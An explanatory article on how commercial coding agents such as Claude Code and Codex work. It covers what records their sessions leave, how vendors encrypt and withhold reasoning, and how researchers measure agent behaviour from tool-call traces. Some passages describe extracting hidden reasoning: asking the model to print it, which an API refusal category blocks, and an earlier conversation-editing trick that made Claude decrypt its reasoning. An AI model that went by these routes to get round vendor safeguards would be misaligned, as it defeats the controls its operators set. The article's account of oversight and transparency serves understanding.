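# Transparency of commercial AI coding agents and what their traces reveal about model behaviour

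## What a coding agent does and what records it leaves

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing test", then searches a software project's code, opens and changes files, and runs commands until it has a reply. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are widely used commercial examples. The language model that directs the work runs on a vendor's servers, while the files it changes are often on the developer's own machine. A session therefore leaves some records that the developer can open and others that only the vendor holds.

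### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test, so other software, called the harness, does this for it. Anthropic's glossary gives an example: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness supplies the tools, runs them, asks the developer for permission where the settings require it, and determines what text the model receives. The word "agent" usually means the model and harness working together, but the software developer Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, uses it only for the harness and compares the model to a brain and the agent to a body. The agent stack is the whole deployed system. It consists of the model, the harness, and settings such as effort, which influences how much work, including reasoning, the model puts into a response.

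Developers can replace either the model or the harness and keep the other. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a harness, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by default when it entered public preview in September 2025. Willison noted in *134 posts tagged “claude-code”* that a single setting switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5. In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, Sung ran Claude Code with GLM 4.7, a non-Anthropic model. Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that a harness's tools, context management and memory often matter as much as the model, which helps explain why a model can seem more capable inside Claude Code or Codex than in a plain chat window.

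A developer always observes the combined effect of the model and the harness. Suppose Claude Code adds a "Co-Authored-By" line to a commit message, though nobody asked for one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the rule may have come from a system reminder, a message that the harness inserts into the conversation next to the developer's own. Or suppose the agent ignores an instruction from the start of a long session. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and when the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit early instructions. In both cases the harness would be the cause, but the developer couldn't tell this from the agent's visible behaviour.

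Developers who write their own harness and directly call the interface that Codex uses still reach the model through a layer that OpenAI controls. The OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex sends a structured request to OpenAI's server, which turns it into the actual prompt. The server also supplies the content of the system message, which has the highest priority in the prompt.

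### The agent loop

Claude Code and Codex work in the same basic cycle, which begins with assembling the prompt. Codex first adds its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of which files and network connections the agent may use, any project instructions the developer has written, and the current directory. The developer's own message comes last and may be a small part of the prompt. In one request that Sung captured from Claude Code, the user message was the single word "count", but the prompt ran to 13,050 tokens (the fragments into which a model's text is divided), with the harness's full list of tools attached.

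The model then generates new tokens from this prompt. Many models first produce working notes, called reasoning text, which Codex receives as a short summary and an encrypted block. The response then contains either a message to the developer or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request with a tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. In Bolin's example, the model generates a call to a tool named "shell" to print the project's README file. Nothing has happened on the developer's machine yet, because the model has only produced text that specifies an action.

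Before running a call, the harness checks it against the permission settings. This may involve asking the developer or, in Claude Code's auto mode, having a separate classifier model review the action. If the harness or the developer refuses, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result. Otherwise the harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation with the call's identifier, which links the result to the request.

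Then the model runs again. Codex sends the entire conversation each time, with the latest call and result at the end, so every prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the one before. An ordered record of the session, its trace, thus builds up as a by-product of running the loop at all. (Writers use the word "turn" in two ways here. For Bolin a turn covers everything from the developer's message to the final reply, while Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* counts each round of calls and results as a turn of its own.)

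The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" in Bolin's example. This closing message is the agent's self-report, and the model writes it the same way it writes everything else. The harness stops at this message whether or not the task is complete. Anthropic therefore advises developers to give the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite, because otherwise the agent alone determines when the work is finished.

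### An example session

An invented session makes the records easier to compare. When a user logs in to a web application, the server issues a token, which is a piece of data that proves who the user is and expires after an hour. One login test signs in, moves a simulated clock forward by 61 minutes and requests a page. The server rejects the request because nothing has refreshed the token. The developer types, "The login test fails once the session is more than an hour old. Please fix it." The agent responds to the request by making 12 tool calls.

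| Call | Type | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | "session expired" | Two matches: the login test and `session.py` |
| 2 | Read | `test_login.py` | The test waits 61 simulated minutes |
| 3 | Read | `session.py` | The code fetches a token once, at login |
| 4 | Read | `token.py` | Tokens last 3,600 seconds; a `refresh_token` function exists |
| 5 | Search | `refresh_token` | One definition, and no code that uses it |
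| 6 | Read | `client.py` | Each request carries the stored token |
| 7 | Read | `auth_config.toml` | The one-hour limit is a deliberate setting |
| 8 | Read | `fake_clock.py` | The simulated clock works correctly |
| 9 | Edit | `session.py` | New code refreshes a token that is about to expire |
| 10 | Edit | `client.py` | Each request now asks for a current token |
| 11 | Test run | `test_login.py` only | All tests in the file pass |
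| 12 | Git diff | Whole project | Two changed files |

The agent then closes with: "Login sessions now refresh their token before it expires. The login tests pass."

If the model issues its calls one at a time, it runs 13 times in this session, once for each of the 12 calls and once for the closing message. It may run fewer times, since one response can hold several calls. Anthropic describes a similar repair in which the model makes five calls in three rounds and writes its reply in a fourth.

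### Where the records go

The developer's screen shows the least complete record. Claude Code collapses tool results, though the developer can click on one to see the full output. In a display that Willison reproduced in October 2025, a search appears as two lines, one giving the pattern and the other reading "Found 47 files". Anthropic also documents a keyboard shortcut that opens a more detailed view. In interactive sessions, summaries of the model's reasoning are hidden by default, but the developer can turn them on.

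The session log, a file that Claude Code writes to the developer's disk during the session, contains much more. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, each line holds a message, a tool call or result, a record of a request to the model, or an item of metadata. Anthropic says the log can also contain the system prompt, tool definitions and request parameters. Claude Code copies file contents and command output into the log unchanged, so if it opens a file of passwords, the passwords end up in the log too. The log is plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions.

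Anthropic built this file so that a developer can resume, rewind or copy a session, rather than to serve as evidence. The format is internal and changes between versions, which can break scripts that read it. Claude Code also deletes logs after 30 days by default. Willison, who had 379 megabytes of them in October 2025, advised his readers to raise the limit to 99,999 days.

API traffic is what passes between the harness and the vendor's server. Unlike the log, it includes everything the model receives, but it leaves no lasting copy on the developer's side. When Sung asked Claude Code for a small change, the model made four tool calls, and the traffic contained nine requests. Five were for the work itself. In the other four, the harness asked for a title, asked for a topic label, sent the one-word "count" message (to warm up a cache, Sung guesses) and asked for a suggestion of what the user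 might type next. Sung also found that when the harness passed a file's contents to the model, it appended a reminder to consider whether the file was malware, which was not in the file itself. He saw all this by adding print statements to the program that relayed the requests, which an ordinary user does not do.

Anthropic's *Data usage* states that Claude Code sends the company all user prompts and model outputs. Tool results go back to the model as part of the next prompt, so Anthropic also receives the text of the six files in the login session. It normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days. It keeps individual subscribers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they allow its use in training.

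Telemetry is a separate, less detailed record that covers operational measures such as latency, reliability and patterns of use, but not code or file paths. Claude Code sends it from the developer's machine to Anthropic by default when the developer uses Anthropic's own API, though the developer can turn it off. It is normally off by default for customers who reach the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

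Developers cannot read the remaining two layers, the full reasoning text and the activations. Anthropic explains that developers can read a summary of the reasoning, while the full text is sent only as an encrypted copy. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Developers do not receive them because the interface to the model accepts and returns text.

| Layer | What the login session leaves there | Who can read it by default |
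|---|---|---|
| Screen display | The request, the closing message, and shortened entries for the 12 calls | The developer |
| Session log | The messages and all 12 calls with their arguments and results; possibly the system prompt and request parameters | The developer, and anyone else with access to the file |
| API traffic | Up to 13 requests for the repair, each with the conversation so far, plus the harness's side requests | The vendor; the developer only after setting up a way to capture it |
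| Reasoning text | The model's notes before its calls, for instance on why it opened `fake_clock.py` | The vendor in full; the developer at most in summary |
| Vendor telemetry | Timings, errors and usage counts, without code or file paths | The vendor |
| Activations | The values the model computed while it processed each prompt | The vendor, if it records them |

The table describes Claude Code running on the developer's machine with Anthropic's API. In a cloud session, the work takes place on a machine that Anthropic manages, unless the customer's organisation hosts the environment.

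### What "transparency" can mean

People who ask for a transparent coding agent may want different things, and a vendor can provide one while withholding another. For example, the log of the login session lists every command but does not include the full reasoning text.

The session log is the main source for people who want to see the agent's actions. It shows that the agent read the failing test in call 2, before changing anything, and did not alter the test to make it pass. It also shows that the agent ran only one test file, not the whole suite. The closing message accurately mentions only the login tests, but a hurried reader could assume the agent ran all the tests. The log cannot show why the agent used the simulated clock.

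An agent's reasoning text may give a reason for a tool call, such as "rule out a fault in the clock first". A developer who reads it learns the stated reason, but can't tell from the text alone whether that reason actually produced the call. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely the stated reason matches what produced the call.

Suppose the developer makes a comparable request a month later, and the agent reads two files instead of six. The two logs show the difference, but to explain it the developer needs the configuration on both dates: the exact model, harness version, system prompt and effort setting. Only some of this information is available. OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex harness and its instructions for particular models, as Bolin points out, but the content of the system message comes from the server. Claude Code's logs may contain some of the configuration,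 if the developer kept the earlier log past the 30 days.

The remaining sense concerns the model's internal computation between the prompt and the tool call. For example, the model may have already identified the expired token as the likely cause when it made its first search, before any of its text mentioned the token. The log and the reasoning text are not enough to determine this. An investigator would need the model's activations and a method for interpreting them, and a commercial model's activations are on the vendor's servers.

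## What vendors withhold and how the withholding works

Reasoning text is hard to withhold because the model has to receive it again after every tool call. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use encryption to solve this problem. The vendor's server can send the reasoning to the harness in a form that only the server can decrypt, and the harness sends it back with its next request. Vendors can withhold other parts of the agent stack without encryption. For example, some of the prompt exists only on the vendor's server, and default settings change from one model to the next.

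### The path of one reasoning block

In the login session above, the agent opened `fake_clock.py` in its eighth call. Suppose the model had first written itself a note to check the simulated clock before changing any code, because the clock could be at fault. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation as of 25 November 2026, explains what happens to a note like this.

The model generates the note in its response, before the tool call. Anthropic's server returns it as a "thinking block" with two fields. The `signature` field contains an encrypted copy of the full note. The `thinking` field contains a summary or is empty, depending on the settings.

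A different model writes the summary, and the model working on the repair never receives it. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. Anthropic also redacts some passages for safety, and the developer gets these as encrypted data with no summary.

The block then reaches the harness, and Claude Code writes it to the session log. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his own logs to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

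After running the call, the harness sends the server the contents of `fake_clock.py` and the thinking block, which it must return unchanged. The server uses the signature to verify that Claude produced the block, then decrypts the note and puts the original wording back into the prompt. It ignores any text the harness has written into an empty `thinking` field. The model therefore continues from its full reasoning, while the developer can read a summary at most. The developer has the complete note on disk but can't decrypt it, because Anthropic holds the key.

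With most recent Claude models, the server keeps these reasoning blocks from earlier turns in the prompt, so the note about the clock could still influence a tool call an hour later. With some older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, the server removes them once the developer sends a new message.

### Display settings and refusals

A setting called `display` determines what the developer can read. It applies to reasoning and to "progress updates", short notes that seven recent Claude models can write between tool calls for the person watching.

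| `display` value | Reasoning | Progress updates | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `summarized` | Summary | Summary | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models |
| `omitted` | Empty field | Empty field | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude 5 and later models |
| `updates` (beta since 1 September 2026) | Empty field | Summary | No model |

Anthropic's example of a progress update resembles the login session. A developer asks why a login test fails after an hour, and before editing a file the model reports, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." Even this update is a summary of a longer note, which the server restores in full on the next request. The model writes at most one update before each tool call and may write none. It writes updates less often at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls.

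Under `summarized`, a progress update looks the same as a summary of reasoning, so someone reading the log can't tell whether the model wrote a passage for the user or for itself. Under `omitted`, both fields are empty, and the answer starts to arrive sooner because the server doesn't send any reasoning text.

No value of `display` returns the raw reasoning. In October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning text, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Anthropic told customers who needed the full text from a Claude 4 model to contact its sales team. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records the same change for customers who use the models through Amazon's cloud.

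A developer might try to get around the setting by asking the model to write out its reasoning in its reply. On six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the API may refuse such a request and label the refusal `reasoning_extraction`. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* listed this category among those in which it measures few false positives. Anthropic advises developers to read the thinking blocks instead, which on these models requires turning on summaries first.

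Turning reasoning off isn't always possible either. Claude Opus 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models return an error if a request tries to disable it. Claude Opus 5 allows requests to disable reasoning only at high effort or below.

### Checks that bind a block to its conversation

Encryption hides a block's contents, but it doesn't by itself stop someone from using the block in another conversation. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) reported experiments on this in May 2026 with OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces. The servers rejected any altered block but accepted unaltered blocks from other sessions and even from other accounts.

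Anthropic has since added further checks, mainly to make distillation harder. The company explains in its help article *Preserved thinking* that a user who edited the conversation before a block could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

The most demanding check covers everything that precedes a block. When a harness sends a block back, the server tests whether the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model produced it. Anthropic's guide for developers, which is also titled *Preserved thinking*, sets out what a harness can and can't change:

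| Change between two requests | Later reasoning blocks |
|---|---|
| Add messages at the end | Remain valid |
| Change the effort setting or the output limit | Remain valid |
| Remove all reasoning blocks before a certain point | Remain valid |
| Edit, reorder or delete an earlier message | Fail |
| Change the system prompt, or edit or remove a tool | Fail |
| Remove a reasoning block from the middle | Fail |

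The last row follows from the way the blocks form a chain: each one records the block before it.

Some common harness techniques fail this check. Suppose a harness adds a reminder after the result of call 4 in the login session, telling the model to ask for independent files together, and deletes it before the next request so that reminders don't pile up. The model produced its latest reasoning block with the reminder in place, so the block no longer matches the conversation.

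By default, the server rejects the whole request with an error stating that the block is "bound to a different conversation". The developer can instead have the server drop the failed block and all later ones. The request then succeeds, but the model continues without the reasoning in those blocks.

Anthropic introduced the check on 1 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1, for API accounts created on or after 31 August. At the time, Anthropic promised in its developer guide that later models would apply it to all users. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which followed over the next five weeks, still exempted older accounts. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, apply the check to every account.

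The server also silently drops blocks that come from the wrong account or an incompatible model. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. Anthropic presents this partly as a privacy measure, since it keeps a leaked transcript from exposing the model's reasoning. A person who switches accounts during a Claude Code session gets a slower response that uses more tokens, because the model no longer has its earlier reasoning.

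Compatibility between models is often one-way. On Anthropic's own API, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 but loses it when it moves back, because only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can use Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks.

Claude Code manages all of this for its users. The checks mostly affect developers who write their own harness, especially those who shorten or rewrite the conversation as it grows.

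### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's system is similar. Its API never returns the raw reasoning, according to OpenAI's documentation as of 22 November 2026. If the developer lets OpenAI store the conversation, the next request needs only the identifier of the previous response. Otherwise, each response contains "reasoning items" with an `encrypted_content` field, which the harness sends back along with the tool results.

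OpenAI provides a summary of a model's reasoning only on request, and customers may have to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from the latest models. In one example in the documentation, the user asks for the capital of France. The model answers in one sentence, while the summary has four, including one about possibly mentioning the city's history and art. The summary is in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"), so it reads like the model's own notes even though OpenAI describes it as the output of a summariser.

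Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI also checks whether the conversation before a reasoning item has changed. Its rules are looser than Anthropic's. A harness can delete whole items as long as it doesn't edit the remaining ones, and if the check finds a mismatch, the server removes the reasoning item instead of rejecting the request. The server also removes reasoning items when the conversation moves to another organisation, a different model family or a less capable model and, from GPT-6.2 on, when the application's identifier for its end user changes. The response can list the reason for each removal.

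Google's API returns each stretch of reasoning as a "thought step". Google's *Gemini thinking*, as of 23 September 2026, describes the step's required `signature` field as an encrypted representation of the model's "internal reasoning state". A second field can hold a summary, but by default the developer gets only the final output. As with OpenAI, the developer can leave the conversation on the vendor's server or manage it locally. A harness that manages it locally must return every thought step exactly as received. Google Cloud warns that even at the minimal thinking level, requests fail with an error if the signatures are missing.

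The developer can still learn how long the hidden text was. OpenAI and Google charge for reasoning tokens, so they report an exact count with each response. In the login session, the developer might learn from this count that the model wrote 2,000 reasoning tokens before opening `fake_clock.py`, but not that they were about the clock.

### What open-weight models expose

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models and read all of their reasoning text. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, uses OpenAI's gpt-oss models to explain why. The model writes its reasoning and its answer as one continuous text, with special markers separating the two. Software outside the model uses the markers to send the reasoning to a separate stream. A vendor that hides the reasoning is therefore withholding text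 that the model has already produced.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that the company provides the model's raw chain of thought for analysis and safety research. But OpenAI advises developers not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer wanted to keep private.

The separation between reasoning and other output depends on what the model learned in training, and it can fail. Ronacher reports that some older models, when reasoning was turned off, wrote their reasoning into shell commands whose output was discarded. A coding agent that did this would leave part of its reasoning in the tool calls recorded in its session log.

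The following table compares what each product shows of its reasoning.

| Product | As of | Shown by default | Available on request | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2025 | Full text | Nothing further | Redacted passages |
| Claude 4 models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 25 November 2026 | Summary | Nothing further | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | 25 November 2026 | Nothing | Summary; progress updates on some models | Yes |
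| OpenAI's reasoning models | 22 November 2026 | Nothing | Summary, on models that support it | Yes, if OpenAI doesn't store the conversation |
| Google's Gemini models | 23 September 2026 | Nothing | Summary | Yes |
| gpt-oss, run by the developer | 19 August 2026 | Full text | Nothing further | None needed |

### Codex's encrypted instructions to subagents

In 2026 OpenAI extended encryption to the instructions that a main coding agent writes for its subagents. A subagent is a separate run of a model that handles one part of a large job. In the login repair, the main agent might tell one subagent to check whether the simulated clock works and another to find every place where the code uses a token.

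Codex began encrypting these instructions in early June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The session history now contained an unreadable string instead of the task description. If a subagent changed the wrong file, the developer couldn't tell from the history whether the main agent had asked for that change. One user filed a bug report asking OpenAI to save a readable copy of each task on the developer's machine.

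For a time, developers using GPT-5.5 could not turn the encryption off, even with the setting meant to disable it, but OpenAI appears to have made that model's instructions readable again. By mid-July, the encryption was compulsory for the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The smallest, Luna, still passed its instructions on in plain text.

Several developers also reported that subagents could not start work because decryption failed. In some cases the main agent and the subagent used the same model, so a mismatch between models can't explain every failure.

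OpenAI had confirmed the change by mid-July but had not explained it. The Decoder considered both protection against distillation and data privacy plausible reasons.

### Prompts and settings on the server

An agent's behaviour also depends on instructions and settings, some of which the vendor's server adds or changes. Bolin's account of Codex shows that the server supplies the system message. Similarly, Anthropic writes the effort level and thinking settings into the prompt, so a developer who changes the effort level also changes the text the model receives.

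Open-weight models show what this text can look like. Ronacher found that the effort setting for gpt-oss is just a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, adds a longer passage at maximum effort, telling the model to be very thorough, break the problem down and test its logic against unusual cases. Ronacher suspects that OpenAI's closed models have a similar setting called "juice", because most of them answer when asked how much juice they have.

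The server can also edit the conversation after it arrives. Anthropic offers developers one feature that summarises older messages and another that clears old tool results. A harness can also mark a system message as temporary. The harness keeps sending that message, but the server leaves it out of the prompt once the next user message or tool result has arrived. When a developer uses any of these features, the requests captured on the developer's side no longer exactly match what the model received.

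Vendors' APIs do not always report the reasoning setting they actually used. If a harness turns reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's server disables reasoning for that request without returning an error. The developer can discover this only by checking whether the response contains thinking blocks. OpenAI lets a harness change the effort mid-conversation, but the response continues to report the effort from the original request. If the harness switched from low effort to high, a log of that field would still show low.

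Defaults also differ between models, so a developer who doesn't set these options can change how the model reasons just by changing the model's name in a request. In Google's API, the default thinking level is high for the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash and medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use reasoning from earlier turns by default, but its earlier models don't. Anthropic turns reasoning on by default for Claude Opus 5 but not for Claude Opus 4.8.

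Anthropic publishes dated notes on changes like these to its API. For example, in an entry for 3 November 2026, the company states that text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries its watermark. All three models had been available for months by then.

### The harness source code

The harness runs on the developer's machine, but its source code isn't necessarily public. OpenAI publishes the code for Codex, as Bolin noted, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* links to the repository of Codex CLI, the version that runs in a terminal.

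Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, when people recovered all of it from source maps in npm, a public registry of software packages. Source maps are files that link a program's compressed code to the original to help with debugging. In *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati searched the code for every company and product it names and counted more than 120 companies.

Some of these references affect what a developer sees. Claude Code can use tools from outside services such as GitHub or Slack, and its source code lists 489 of these tools by name. The screen shows a compact summary of the output when the model calls a listed tool, and the full output when it calls any other outside tool. The harness checks only the tool's name, not which service provides it.

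Ong and Vikati found another list of 89 website entries, mostly documentation for programming languages and software, that Claude Code may fetch without the user supplying an address. They also found code that detects which of 29 environments the program is running in, such as GitHub's Codespaces or Amazon's Lambda, and the program reports the result to Anthropic as telemetry. Other code recognises seven gateways, which are intermediary services that some companies use to route their requests to a model.

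The leak also showed that calls to some outside services pass through Anthropic's servers. Code comments mark the tools for Slack, Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar, BigQuery and the medical database PubMed as available this way. Two parts of the code conflict on whether Datadog, a monitoring service, is too, and Ong and Vikati did not resolve the conflict.

They concluded that none of these lists changes which tools Claude recommends. But they searched only the harness, and the recommendations come from the model. The leak contained one version of a program that Anthropic updates often, so some entries may have changed since March.

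### Which model answered

A different model from the one requested may produce the response. Anthropic's API has a `fallbacks` option for requests that the first model refuses. The developer can name the replacement models or, since 24 July 2026, choose a default mode in which Anthropic selects them based on the type of refusal. The feature was in beta at that date.

Such a switch can show up in the API response. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 handles the first seven calls of the login session, the API refuses the next request, and Claude Opus 5.5 takes over. Opus 5.5 receives the earlier messages and tool results but none of Fable 5.2's reasoning, because Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks aren't compatible with Opus 5.5. If the harness has asked for a report of dropped blocks, the response gives a model mismatch as the reason. Anthropic tells developers to expect this after a fallback, or when software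 called a router chooses the model for each request.

The report misses some model switches, because it appears only when the new model can't use the old one's blocks. A switch from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 would not produce a report. OpenAI's equivalent has the same limitation, because compatible reasoning stays in place when a conversation moves to a more capable model in the same family.

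A developer who suspects that a model has changed could rerun the same task and compare the results, though results also vary by chance. Developers used to be able to reduce this variation with a parameter called temperature, but Anthropic's recent models reject any value other than the default. Since 21 October 2026, the newest version of the API has rejected the parameter for every Claude model.

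The comparison also requires access to the old model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, and API requests to it now return an error. Researchers can apply for continued access. Other developers can still read the logs of their Opus 4.1 sessions but can no longer rerun the tasks on that model.

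## How tool-call records are turned into measurements of behaviour

To compare thousands of sessions, or logs from different harnesses, researchers first convert each trace into a list of actions from a common set and then compute measures from the list. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, did this for 143,209 traces from 125 agent stacks built on 117 models. The traces come from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that gives agents real issues from software projects and runs tests to check whether they solved them.

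### Making traces comparable

Tools for the same action differ between harnesses. In the login session, the agent read `session.py` with a file-reading tool. In a harness that offers only a command line, the model might have run `sed -n '1,200p' session.py`, which prints the first 200 lines of the file. Someone who counted calls to a tool named "Read" would find one in the first log and none in the second, although both agents read the file.

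The conversion starts by pairing each call with its result, because the call alone doesn't show whether an edit succeeded or a test passed.

A program called a parser then assigns each call to a category, based on the tool's name, its arguments and any shell command they contain. Badertdinov and Golubev's parser has ten categories: exploring directories, searching, reading a file, changing a file, running tests, inspecting the changes so far (for example with `git diff`), building or installing packages, other operations, operations that don't touch the project, and unknown. It also uses the file's path to check whether the agent was working on a test file, and records whether a change created, edited or deleted something.

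Shell commands are the hardest tool calls to classify, because two that look alike can do opposite things. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) searches each command for keywords in a fixed order of priority, and counts `cat main.c` as reading a file and `cat<<'EOF'>main.c` as writing one.

Other researchers automate more of the work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) presents ProcGrep, a library that combines single actions into larger units. It merges the two actions that most often occur side by side, such as a search followed by a read, into a new unit, then repeats the process. Oderinwale stopped at 192 units. Language models use the same method, byte-pair encoding, to build tokens out of characters.

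The system in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looks for an existing parser that fits the log format and generates a new one if there is none. It then separates steps that only inspect the project from steps that change it, and arranges them in a tree where each change opens a new level. The tree shows what the agent looked at before each change.

### The measures

The login session is short enough to compute the common measures by hand.

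| Measure | How to compute it | Login session |
|---|---|---|
| Total actions | All attempted tool calls, including rejected ones | 12 |
| Exploration share | (Directory listings + searches + file reads) ÷ executed actions | 8 ÷ 12 = 67% |
| Reads per edit | File reads ÷ edits | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 |
| Writes outside test files | Successful changes to files other than tests | 2 |
| Test invocations | Runs of a recognised test framework | 1 |
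| Repeated failures | Failed calls that repeat the failed call just before them | 0 |
| Unproductive tail | Calls after the last successful write outside test files or passing test, whichever is later | 1 |

Six of these are Badertdinov and Golubev's main measures. The exception is reads per edit, the ratio that fell in users' logs of Claude Code in 2026.

A repeated failure is counted only when the same command fails in two consecutive tool calls. If the login test fails and the agent reruns it without changing anything, a second failure adds one to the count. The second failure isn't counted if the agent edits `session.py` between the two runs, because the failed calls are no longer adjacent. This keeps the normal cycle of testing and fixing out of the count.

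The "unproductive tail" can include useful calls, despite its name. In the login session, the tail is call 12, in which the agent ran `git diff` after the tests had passed, a check many developers would want. If a run has no successful write outside the test files and no passing test, the tail includes every call, even searches that were useful.

The unit of counting also affects the result. *ProgramBench* gives a model a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write source code that behaves the same way. Yang and colleagues ran all models in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 93 and 94 calls to the model's API per task, but the median number of individual commands was 157 for Opus 4.7 and 92 for Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of 868 commands and GPT-5.4 had 17.

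Counting tool calls doesn't show how the code grew, so Yang and colleagues replayed every command that changed a file and saved a copy of the files after each turn. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single turn and modified existing files only 1.2 times per run. Sonnet 4.6 modified existing files 18.3 times per run, and its largest single edit typically contributed 44% of the final code.

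### Errors in classification

Badertdinov and Golubev tested their parser on 500 actions from traces they hadn't used to develop it. Six language models classified the same actions without access to the parser's answers. Where at least five gave the same answer, that answer became the reference. The parser matched the reference on 82.4% of actions for the main category and 96.6% for how the agent read a file. The match was lower for whether the target was a test file (77.0%) and for the type of change (68.8%).

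The sample deliberately included many rare actions, so these figures don't measure the parser's accuracy on an ordinary trace. No human checked the labels, so mistakes shared by the six models may have gone unnoticed. The test also doesn't validate the measures of repeated failures or the unproductive tail, because it covered only single actions and those measures depend on the order of several.

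One misclassified call can change a measure considerably. Suppose the agent in the login session had changed `client.py` with a short Python script, and the parser had labelled the call "unknown". Reads per edit would rise from 3 to 6. The exploration share would rise from 67% to 73%, because the total excludes unknown actions.

Errors like this are most misleading when they affect one model more than another. In the benchmark's generic command-line harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its recognised edits through Python scripts, compared with 7.7% for Claude Opus 5. If the parser misses some of these scripts, it will undercount Sol's edits more than Opus 5's. Running more tasks wouldn't correct this, because the parser would make the same mistake each time.

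### Agents with equal success rates

Benchmarks usually report only the solve rate, the percentage of tasks an agent completes. Badertdinov and Golubev wanted to know whether agents with the same solve rate work the same way. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness with different models, had at least 50 tasks in common and had solve rates within one percentage point. The median difference in solve rate was 0.4 points.

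For each pair, the researchers compared the six measures task by task. To judge whether a difference was reliable, they resampled the tasks many times and recalculated the difference each time. They counted a measure as different only if the 95% interval for its difference excluded zero. All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three.

Chance could still explain some of this, because an agent rarely takes the same path twice. To measure how much, Badertdinov and Golubev compared agents with themselves, which they call a split-half control. They took four of an agent's five runs on each task, split them randomly into two halves and compared the halves as if they came from different agents. They did this 100 times for both agents in each of the 60 pairs, or 12,000 times in total.

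| Measures that differ | Two halves of the same stack | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 30.53% | 100% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 6.40% | 100% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 0.78% | 96.7% |

The first row shows why the control was worth running. A 95% interval gives a false difference about 5% of the time, so with six independent measures, about 26% of comparisons would show at least one. The evidence that two agents work differently is weak if only one measure differs and strong if three do.

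The control rules out chance, but it can't detect a parser that handles one model's commands worse than another's, because both halves of a stack contain the same errors. It also doesn't measure the size of the differences. Two agents with equal solve rates may have solved different tasks, which could require different amounts of searching or testing.

Three case studies avoid this last problem. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same harness, and each solved the three tasks in all five runs. On a task from the PyPSA project, Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test invocations, while Sol averaged 15.0 and 3.4. On a task from ytmusicapi, Opus 5 averaged 25.4 exploration and reading actions, and Sol averaged 4.6.

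The second comparison is limited because calls can request very different amounts of text. In one ytmusicapi run, Sol asked for 800 lines of a file in a single call, while Opus 5 limited a search to 20 lines of output. An agent with fewer reads may therefore have read just as much text. Reads per edit has the same limitation, since the ratio falls if a model starts to read more of a file at a time.

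### Changes in model version and effort

Some differences between model versions are easy to see in the traces. Badertdinov and Golubev ran several Claude Opus models on 110 tasks in the generic harness at high effort. The share of file reads that used `sed -n`, which prints selected lines, rose from 6.9% with Opus 4.6 to 58.8% with Opus 4.7. For the GPT models, run at medium effort, the average number of actions per task fell from 24.4 with GPT-5.4 to 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

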